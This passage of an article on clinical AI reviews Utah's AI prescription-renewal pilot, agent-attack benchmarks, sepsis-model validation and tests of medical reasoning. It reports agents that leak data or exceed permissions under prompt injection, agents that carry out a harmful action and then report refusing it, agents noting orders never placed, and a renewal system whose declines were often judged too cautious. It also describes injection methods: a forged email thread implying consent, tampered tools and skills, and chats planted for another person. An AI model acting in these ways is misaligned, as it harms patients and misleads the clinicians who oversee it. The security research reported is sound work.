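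Pavelle's reply is weaker on the note. Axios quotes him as saying that, across the country, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before it is authorised. The note is written for that physician, so although it can't authorise a prescription, it may still persuade the physician to do so. Doctronic's advertising makes this more likely. The company says on its website that its treatment plans match those of board-certified clinicians 99.2% of the time, and a doctor who believes that figure has less reason to look for mistakes.

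The fixed list also has a limit that neither side discussed much. The list can keep out a wrong drug, and the stored prescription can keep out a wrong dose, but neither shows whether the patient should still be taking the medicine. For example, some common blood pressure drugs can harm an unborn child, so a woman who has become pregnant may need to stop taking one that has suited her for years. The system asks about such changes and gets her answers through the conversation. If she answers wrongly, or the model misreads her, the system could cause harm by renewing a drug that is on the list at its usual dose.

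Pavelle conceded that people might seek improper doses of drugs on the list but doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. That makes sense for a patient who wants drugs, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to hurt someone else. Mindgard points out that a person could tamper with a chat and leave it for another member of the household.

The state took a position close to the company's. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had therefore required several layers of safeguards. Its status update from about April, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledged that the red-team report (by testers who act as attackers) had identified potential vulnerabilities, but judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to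 typical users". This is probably right, but it does not cover attackers. The office also said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. At that point a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of how the system would perform on its own.

### The medical board and the pilot's progress

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. They also raised a medical objection that applies even without hackers. Every renewal, they wrote, requires someone to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without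 this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and the fixed list leaves the same gap open.

The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician approved every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it did not address the board's main worry about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported the board's call alongside Mindgard's findings, but the letter doesn't mention those findings.

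Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press article, that in July the company still expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. Perrone also found that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program was a doctor. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase and that the state had set up a joint working group with the board.

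Results from the first five months are mildly encouraging. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors, but 91% is the fairer figure because getting a second opinion only after a disagreement can't lower the agreement rate and may raise it.

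In the other 28% of cases, the system declined to renew and passed the patient on. Physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. This would save some patients a delay, but it would also reduce the margin that protects patients whose answers are wrong or incomplete.

Doctronic's own physicians made all of these judgements, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other and that most disagreements carried mild risk. The slides also note the removal of one drug from the permitted list.

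The numbers are small. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that the public radio station KUER published in October, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests from January to September. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the early results, probably because the two figures count different things. Even if every request counted towards the 250 that physicians must review in each group of medicines, at most nine groups could have reached that number by September. And if 600 renewals had caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 200, by the usual statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

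The pilot was still running under its agreement on December 1, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A week earlier, the state had published a draft law on clinical AI. Under the draft, checking a sample of outputs, or checking outputs after they have reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. The pilot's second and third phases would not meet that standard.

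Utah has approved other systems with fewer built-in limits. In March it allowed Legion Health to renew psychiatric prescriptions with AI. In October it approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of that month's approvals lets Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Pavelle's best argument, that his system can only repeat what a doctor has already prescribed, doesn't apply to a system that writes first prescriptions.

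### Agents that act under attack

Mindgard's test ended before any action, so it can't show how often an attacked agent does something harmful. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this. Its more than 50 simulated copies of common programs, such as email, calendars and payment services, covered 14 fields of work and let agents act without affecting anyone. Of the 6,682 tasks, 3,876 involved an attack, and the rest tested whether the agent could do legitimate work.

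After each attack, a program checked the state of the simulated software, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. Whether an attack counted as successful therefore depended on what the agent had done, not on what it wrote about its actions. Some attacks were indirect and others direct, and in some direct attacks the user had also planted material.

Attacks succeeded against every agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools). Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's ADK (55.7%), and direct attacks against OpenClaw running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%). More than 25% of attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most resistant framework. The frameworks ran different models, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to the frameworks alone. Agents built on OpenAI's toolkit, Claude Code and OpenClaw were more vulnerable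 to direct attacks than to indirect ones, while agents built on Google's Gemini models resisted direct attacks better.

These percentages combine all 14 fields, from finance to customer service, so they aren't estimates for hospitals. They are also rates for strong attacks. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker with more than 200 strategies to find attacks that worked on a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed the results. A crudely written instruction in a referral letter would probably succeed less often.

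Agents resisted requests for harmful content fairly well but were much easier to lead into leaking data or exceeding their permissions. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models to refuse harmful content. A model that refuses to write dangerous content may therefore still take dangerous actions, particularly when the harm appears only over several steps that each look harmless. Communication programs, such as email and calendars, were also more vulnerable than payment and shopping programs, which matters to clinics because clinical agents spend much of their time on letters and messages.

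In one of the attacks, a forged email thread implied that the user had already approved the release of confidential data. The agent inferred consent, retrieved the data and sent it out. A clinical agent could make the same mistake if it read a false statement that a patient had agreed to share her file.

Attacks planted in emails and documents succeeded less often than attacks that tampered with the agent's tools or its "skills", the instruction files it loads for particular jobs. A hospital that inspects incoming letters but installs outside tools without checking them would be guarding against the less successful kind of attack.

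Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits also often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the agents request several tool calls at once without considering each one's consequences. In a clinic, an agent might report that it had declined to order a drug after already sending the order to the pharmacy. *PhysicianBench* found the opposite mismatch, where agents recorded an action in the note but didn't place the order.

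### Harm to patients

No patient injury has been documented from prompt injection in the Utah pilot or from the Copilot flaw. Mindgard's patient was fictional, and the medical experiments used simulated conversations, stored images and videos, and written cases, none of which affected anyone's care. The evidence that injection could injure a patient therefore comes from tests and from what is known about how doctors and software handle a wrong order.

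The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because a wrong dose caused by a planted line would look like any other prescribing error. To find the cause, someone would have to check the text the agent had read, which might already have been deleted, like the original chat in Mindgard's test.

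## Unfamiliar hospitals, patients and periods

A prediction model can also go wrong without any tampering if patterns it learned elsewhere don't hold at the hospital using it. The longest record of this comes from programs that calculate a risk score from a patient's record or image and are simpler than language models. Hospitals have used such scores for years, and an agent may now find one in a patient's file.

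### Signs that hold in one hospital only

Training strengthens any pattern that helps a model predict the right answer in the training data, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with disease. In a classic example from 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so an image's source could help predict the diagnosis. A network could identify that source more than 99.9% of the time, and pneumonia detection was often less accurate at hospitals outside the training data. The type of scanner can give a similar clue. Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a model that recognises portable images can predict serious illness without using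 anything in the lungs.

Recognising the hospital can raise a program's AUC considerably. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 300 of A's but only 10 of B's show pneumonia. A program gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the chance that the first comes from A and the second from B is 300/310 × 990/1,690, or about 57%. In another 42% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.78, even though the program uses only the hospital to score images. At either hospital alone it would be 0.50, which is no better than chance. A test on new images from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem.

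In patient records, the clues often come from what staff do. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, the order becomes data. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who studies such models, suspects that some of the data behind Epic's sepsis score encode clinicians' suspicions in this way. Billing codes are another source. If developers use them to decide which training patients had a disease, the model partly learns how those hospitals bill.

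The signs of a disease can also differ between departments of the same hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so the percentages exaggerate the difference if intensive care had fewer cases.

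### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic had developed it on pooled data from three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

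Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 admissions at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). The model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. It missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

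Karandeep Singh, who worked on the test, traced the problem to the outcome Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Singh agreed that the definitions differed and said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. But hospitals buy the model to find sepsis, and predicting a billing code is a poor substitute for that.

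External tests of version 1 have found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, a range given by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The two ends of this range come from very different tests. The 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had. The 0.47 comes from Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, who studied 77,582 admissions at Michigan and varied which of a patient's scores counted:

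| Scores that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before the first order that suggested treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. When Kamran and colleagues excluded the scores calculated after those orders, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the decline occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, they built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Most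 of the decline probably came from having less data, and the rest from the model's reliance on what clinicians had already decided.

Performance also varied between hospitals when the model and method stayed the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one network. The two lowest were at the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower the AUC by itself. The likelier reason, reported in Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, is that these hospitals treat sicker patients, including more with cancer, whose other illnesses can look like sepsis.

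Epic's sepsis alarm was little help at two county emergency departments in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. The alarm caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases it was meant to catch within its six-hour window, and 7.6% of alarms were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Most patients were Hispanic or Black, and the researchers think this difference from the patients in Epic's data contributed to the poor result, but they didn't compare the model's accuracy between ethnic groups, so their study can't confirm it.

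A model can be disrupted by a change of period even within the same hospital. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, sepsis alarms rose at 24 hospitals in four health systems although patient numbers had fallen, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports a 43% rise. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alarms may have been correct, but staff still had to deal with them, and Michigan switched the alarms off that April.

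### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The largest test so far covers 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits that ended without admission. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected the scores as the hospitals produced them, after each health system had retrained the model. To compare the four systems, they set each one's alarm threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

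| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
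| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alarms to check per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

When a disease is rare, a model can have a high AUC even though most of its alarms are false, as at MetroHealth. The alarm goes off in only 4% of visits without sepsis there, but there are 55 such visits for every visit with sepsis, so about four in five alarms are false. The model's AUC is lower at Oregon, but its predictive value is better because sepsis is more than three times as common there.

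The AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth were also high partly because many cases were easy. Half of the visits there lasted about five hours or less, so many patients were probably well enough to go home from the emergency department. The effect of such cases can be large. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a study at Mass General Brigham, reports an AUC of 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the higher figure therefore came from separating patients who could go home from those who had to stay, which emergency doctors already do.

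The 60% in the comparison also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Version 2 is still clearly better than version 1, which scored the same visits in the background and reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. It also did better before clinicians had acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. When Dutta and colleagues cut off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order, the AUC changed little, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order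 instead.

One weakness of the four-system study is that clinicians could see the new alarms. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. These orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alarm could be counted as correct because of the orders it prompted. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small. But version 1 was already setting off alarms at all four systems, so the earlier rate doesn't show what the rate would be without alarms.

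### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers define it by combinations of entries in the record. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same 198,494 visits in 2024, while the hospitals hid the model's scores from clinicians. They had trained the model locally on Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, which combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. SEP-1, the basis for American hospital quality reports, relies on signs of inflammation and organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance, requires a longer course of antibiotics.

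| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUC is highest under SEP-1, but its share of correct alarms is highest under Sepsis-3. Only the rule for deciding who had sepsis changed; the patients and the model's scores stayed the same. AUC varies by 0.09 across the definitions, nearly as much as it differs between Michigan and MetroHealth. A hospital therefore can't compare its result with a published one unless both used the same definition. Even the same definition can classify patients differently at two hospitals if one orders cultures more readily than the other.

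### Counting patients or counting scores

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week has more than 600. Most studies reduce these to one score per patient, usually the highest. Tuttle and colleagues used 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals to compare this method with one that evaluates the scores as they arrive. They used Epic's version 2 without local retraining and hid its scores from clinicians.

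The AUC was 0.86 when calculated per patient, with 6 false alarms for every correct one, but 0.62 when calculated per prediction, with 24. For the per-patient figures, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards any false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off days earlier. It also depends on knowing whether sepsis will begin within eight hours, which a nurse who sees an alarm doesn't know.

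The other two studies also evaluated single predictions but found much higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours in the four systems and 0.84 over 8 hours at Mass General Brigham. Local retraining may explain some of the gap. The way the AUC was calculated probably explains more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and then averaged them, so patients were compared only with others who had been in hospital equally long. Pooling all hours raises the AUC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

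Hospitals often silence repeat alarms for several hours to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms, although most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same interval, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think it fell because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one.

The best way to count depends on how the alarms are used. If an alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting patients makes sense. If each alarm interrupts a nurse, the count of 24 false alarms is more relevant.

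### Prediction models built by AI agents

AI agents can now build such prediction models themselves. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, gave four research agents 15 medical prediction tasks, with 12 hours for each attempt and three attempts per task. The agents wrote the code, chose the method and checked their own results on the training data, but never saw the correct answers for the test patients. In five tasks, the test patients came from a different hospital, study or period. Zhou and colleagues divided each score on these by the score on a matching task without the change, after rescaling so that an uninformative prediction scored zero:

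| Change between training and test | Simple standard model | AI agents' models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence or death: from a Dutch registry to a separate trial | 100% | 85–99% |
| Breast cancer death: later years of diagnosis | 99% | 97–103% |
| Death in intensive care: new hospitals | 99% | 99–100% |
| Sepsis: new hospital | 52% | 41–63% |
| Sepsis: new hospital, with 500 of its patients added to the training data | 65% | 34–67% |

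Models that predicted death in intensive care performed almost the same at a new hospital, but the sepsis models lost about half their score. One likely reason is that the mortality models were trained on data from many hospitals, so patterns peculiar to one hospital did little to help them predict, whereas the sepsis models were trained on data from a single hospital system. Death is also a much clearer outcome than the onset of sepsis. The sepsis score gives credit for alarms raised at the right time, so it depends on the alarm threshold as well as on how the model ranks patients. Thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, which suggests that a threshold chosen for one may work badly in another.

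Adding 500 local patients helped only some of the models. The coding agent Codex improved its score from 0.231 to 0.299. But the score fell from 0.268 to 0.253 for Autoresearch, which uses Codex with a fixed routine for improving its work. The 34% at the bottom of the range comes from one valid attempt by another agent, AI Scientist v2.

The agents checked their models' results by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid attempts. Such a check would have exposed a weakness in all four tasks on predicting death in intensive care, where every model did worst on the oldest third of patients. The average gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084, about the same as for the simple standard models. Epic's version 2 was also weaker for older patients at the Boston hospitals, where its AUC was 0.86 or higher for patients under 70 and 0.75 for older ones. It raised a false alarm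 for about a third of the older patients without sepsis.

The agents' models also tended to give misleading probabilities. Two models that predicted readmission of diabetic patients had AUCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but the first model's probabilities were off by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the second's by 15.4. Much of this problem arose because agents submitted a patient's rank as a probability, which doesn't affect the AUC. When Zhou and colleagues also asked for accurate probabilities, the average error on the readmission task fell from 17.2 to 1.6 points. Most of the attempts used Qwen3.8 Flash, a fairly cheap language model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Codex's average probability error across all tasks was about as low as that of the standard models, though its main scores barely changed.

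### Agents that read risk scores

Suppose an agent opens a patient's file and finds a sepsis score of 30. At Michigan, that is more than twice the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, while at Emory and MetroHealth it is below the threshold that catches the same share. The agent can't tell from the score alone which situation it is in. Dutta and colleagues also point out that the model's scale is not a percentage risk, so a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk. A hospital could avoid this misreading by telling the agent what share of its own patients with that score went on to develop sepsis, and how it defined sepsis.

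An agent could also count the same evidence twice. If a patient has a 5% risk of sepsis and an order for antibiotics multiplies the odds by 6, the estimated risk becomes 24%. A high score from a sepsis model adds no information if it is high only because the model used the same order as an input. An agent that treats the score as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by 6 again would arrive at 65%. A doctor could make this mistake too, but a doctor who placed the order would at least know the reason for it.

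An agent might make a noisy alarm more useful, because it doesn't tire of false alarms and could check each alarm against the notes, which version 2 doesn't use, before alerting a nurse. It is riskier for the hospital to have the agent prepare a blood culture and antibiotics whenever the alarm goes off. If 13% of alarms were correct, as at Michigan, about seven out of eight patients tested and treated this way would not have sepsis. Some of those patients would have organs failing for another reason, and with a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics on file, they could meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The hospital would then count these false alarms as correct, and the model would appear to have improved.

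## Unfamiliar questions and working conditions for language models

Unlike a sepsis score, a language model has read most of the public medical literature, and few diseases are completely new to it. Even if nearly all clinical work is out of distribution for such a model, as Kellogg and colleagues suggest, some departures from familiar material will do far more harm than others. Several of them have little to do with medical knowledge:

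| What is unfamiliar | Example from a clinic | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the question | An agent has to choose a reason for referral from a menu, and none of them fits | It picks the nearest one |
| The case | A patient's blood pressure looks dangerously low, but only in an arm with a narrowed artery | It treats her for shock |
| The wording | A patient writes that she "came over funny" on the stairs | It overlooks a possible faint |
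| The data | Nobody has recorded the patient's weight, and two kidney tests disagree | It works out a drug dose anyway |
| The workload | Twelve patients arrive within six hours | It diagnoses a patient correctly but never orders his treatment |

### Exam questions without the right answer

A model could do well in medical exams by learning which answers usually go with which questions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions in March and April 2025.

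| Model | Correct, original version | Correct, altered version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 26 |

The article is inconsistent about the three models in the middle. Its text gives a loss of 23 questions for Claude, 25 for Gemini and 18 for GPT-4o. The rows of its table add up, but it's unclear which of these three models each row belongs to.

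The altered version may be harder even for someone who reasons well. A test-taker can choose an ordinary option by recognising it as the right answer, but can safely choose "none of the other answers" only after ruling out every other option. Exam questions also tend to ask for the best next step, and when the right answer is replaced, one of the remaining options is still the best of those left. The clinician's check was meant to deal with this problem. It excluded 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another option was still defensible, but a single clinician may have missed a few more. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how much the new format would lower a person's score.

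The differences between models are inconclusive. Two models each got 63 of the original questions right, but one then lost 6 and the other lost 23, so the format is harder for some models than for others. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost least. They may have relied less on familiar answers, or may only have been better at eliminating options. Two further tests would help to distinguish these explanations. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase would show whether the wording alone causes errors, and asking the questions without any options would show whether a model can produce the answer without them.

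The result matters for agents even if the objection is largely right. Clinical software is full of menus, and an agent choosing a diagnosis code or an order set needs to detect when no option fits. Newer models have replaced all six models tested, though, and their performance may drop less.

### Cases that defeat the usual association

Bedi and colleagues changed only the answer options. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 100 multiple-choice questions about patients with unusual cases. The questions test for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one. Some contain strong cues for a common diagnosis along with a fact that rules it out. Others put a test result near the usual cutoff for treatment in a patient for whom that cutoff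 doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information, which is sometimes the only justified choice.

One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant. In exam questions, anticoagulant use usually points to a brain bleed, and GPT-4o suspected one here, partly because the patient's brain-wave recording was abnormal. Another question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, and o1 answered that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

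Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Some models with extra medical training scored close to zero because their answers strayed from the question. Kim and colleagues had tried to rule out missing knowledge as a cause of wrong answers by including only questions that at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer.

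They also ran every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days each time, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident, repeating the same wrong answer far too consistently. Asking such a model again, or taking a vote among its answers, would therefore be a weak check on such mistakes.

At least three of the five physicians were wrong on 20 of the questions. The physicians' average accuracy was 36% on those 20 and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest. The questions most physicians missed were about as hard for the model as the rest, so the model and the physicians seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. This is mildly encouraging for a clinic where a doctor checks the agent's work, because a doctor is most useful as a check when the two don't make the same mistakes.

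Kim and colleagues accept that few doctors will ever see patients like these. They designed the questions to find weaknesses, so a score of 52% is not an estimate of how often a model errs in practice. The comparison group was also small, with five physicians. The models date from about 2024. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, and Kim and colleagues thought that newer reasoning models might overcome the effect.

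### Real consultations with irrelevant details changed

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence in *First, do NOHARM*, which they have since updated with models tested in May and June 2026. They rewrote 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, similar to those behind *PhysicianBench*, so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists then chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that made the patient look different without affecting the right advice, giving 1,000 variants in total.

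Every model gave worse advice on the variants than on the original cases. The objection to the altered-option study doesn't apply here, because the models wrote free text in both versions and the task stayed the same. The change is close to a pure covariate shift. Four commercial tools that search the medical literature before they answer declined less than general models.

The study's main purpose was to measure harm. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions. An error counted as severe if all three gave the action the most extreme rating, meaning that recommending it, or leaving it out, could badly harm the patient. Among 20 recent models and the four search tools, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Advising no action at all would have produced a severe error in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was only about a third lower than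 that, while the best system's was more than nine-tenths lower.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these are probably artefacts of the scoring, since the grading program often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Omissions still deserve the attention Wu and colleagues give them, because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one, so a busy doctor has no visible error to object to.

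A randomised trial with 101 American physicians tested how people use such advice. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with AI available were better than those written without it, but worse than those the leading models wrote alone. The chat records show that this was because the physicians left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have outscored both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own, which missed things the physicians thought of.

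### Requests from new groups of users

The consultations in that study came from doctors, who, unlike patients, describe a problem in roughly the way a textbook does. The largest study of what happens when a model's users change comes from outside medicine. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer was better than that of the same base model trained on requests like those in the test.

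| What changed between training and test | Similarity of the requests (random samples: 0.96) | Lost to the opponent | Beat the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Averaged over the three kinds of change, the models lost 73% of comparisons, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the opponent's answer. The article calls this a large performance drop, but the figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy. The preferred answers may have been more accurate, or just closer to the length and style that suited those users.

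Requests differed slightly more between periods than between groups of users (first column), yet the loss rate was twice as high for groups. This suggests another reason for caution, because much of that gap probably comes from the design of the tests. In the tests over time, the opponent's training data also covered the earlier months, so both models had learned from similar material. In the tests across user groups, the two models had learned from entirely different people.

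Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of requests to see what had changed. Later requests were longer and included more rules for the answer. Heavy users kept sending the same template with small variations. Requests from different places varied in language and cultural references, and at least one from Paris was in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

A hospital could create a similar mismatch by training a small model on its doctors' requests and then letting patients use it. Patients leave out facts a doctor would include, mention the worrying symptom last, and use their own names for their tablets. A large general model has learned from a much wider range of people, so its performance would probably drop less, but this study didn't test one.

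### A six-hour shift in a simulated emergency department

All of these tests present one question at a time. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an agent in charge of a simulated emergency department, as the only doctor, for a six-hour shift divided into 72 five-minute turns. Twelve patients arrive at intervals, and the department has four beds, six nurses and one scanner of each type. A full examination takes the agent two turns, a basic blood test comes back after half an hour, and specialists may be slow to respond.

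Each seriously ill patient has a hidden deadline, which is 30 to 60 minutes in for the most severe conditions, such as shock from blood loss, and 90 to 120 minutes in for others. If the agent hasn't carried out the critical actions by then, the patient's vital signs start to worsen. The language model GPT-4.1 generates the patients' symptoms and test results, and later grades the agent from 1 to 5 on its diagnosis, its critical actions, their timeliness and where it sent the patient next.

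These are the averages for 120 patients in ten shifts:

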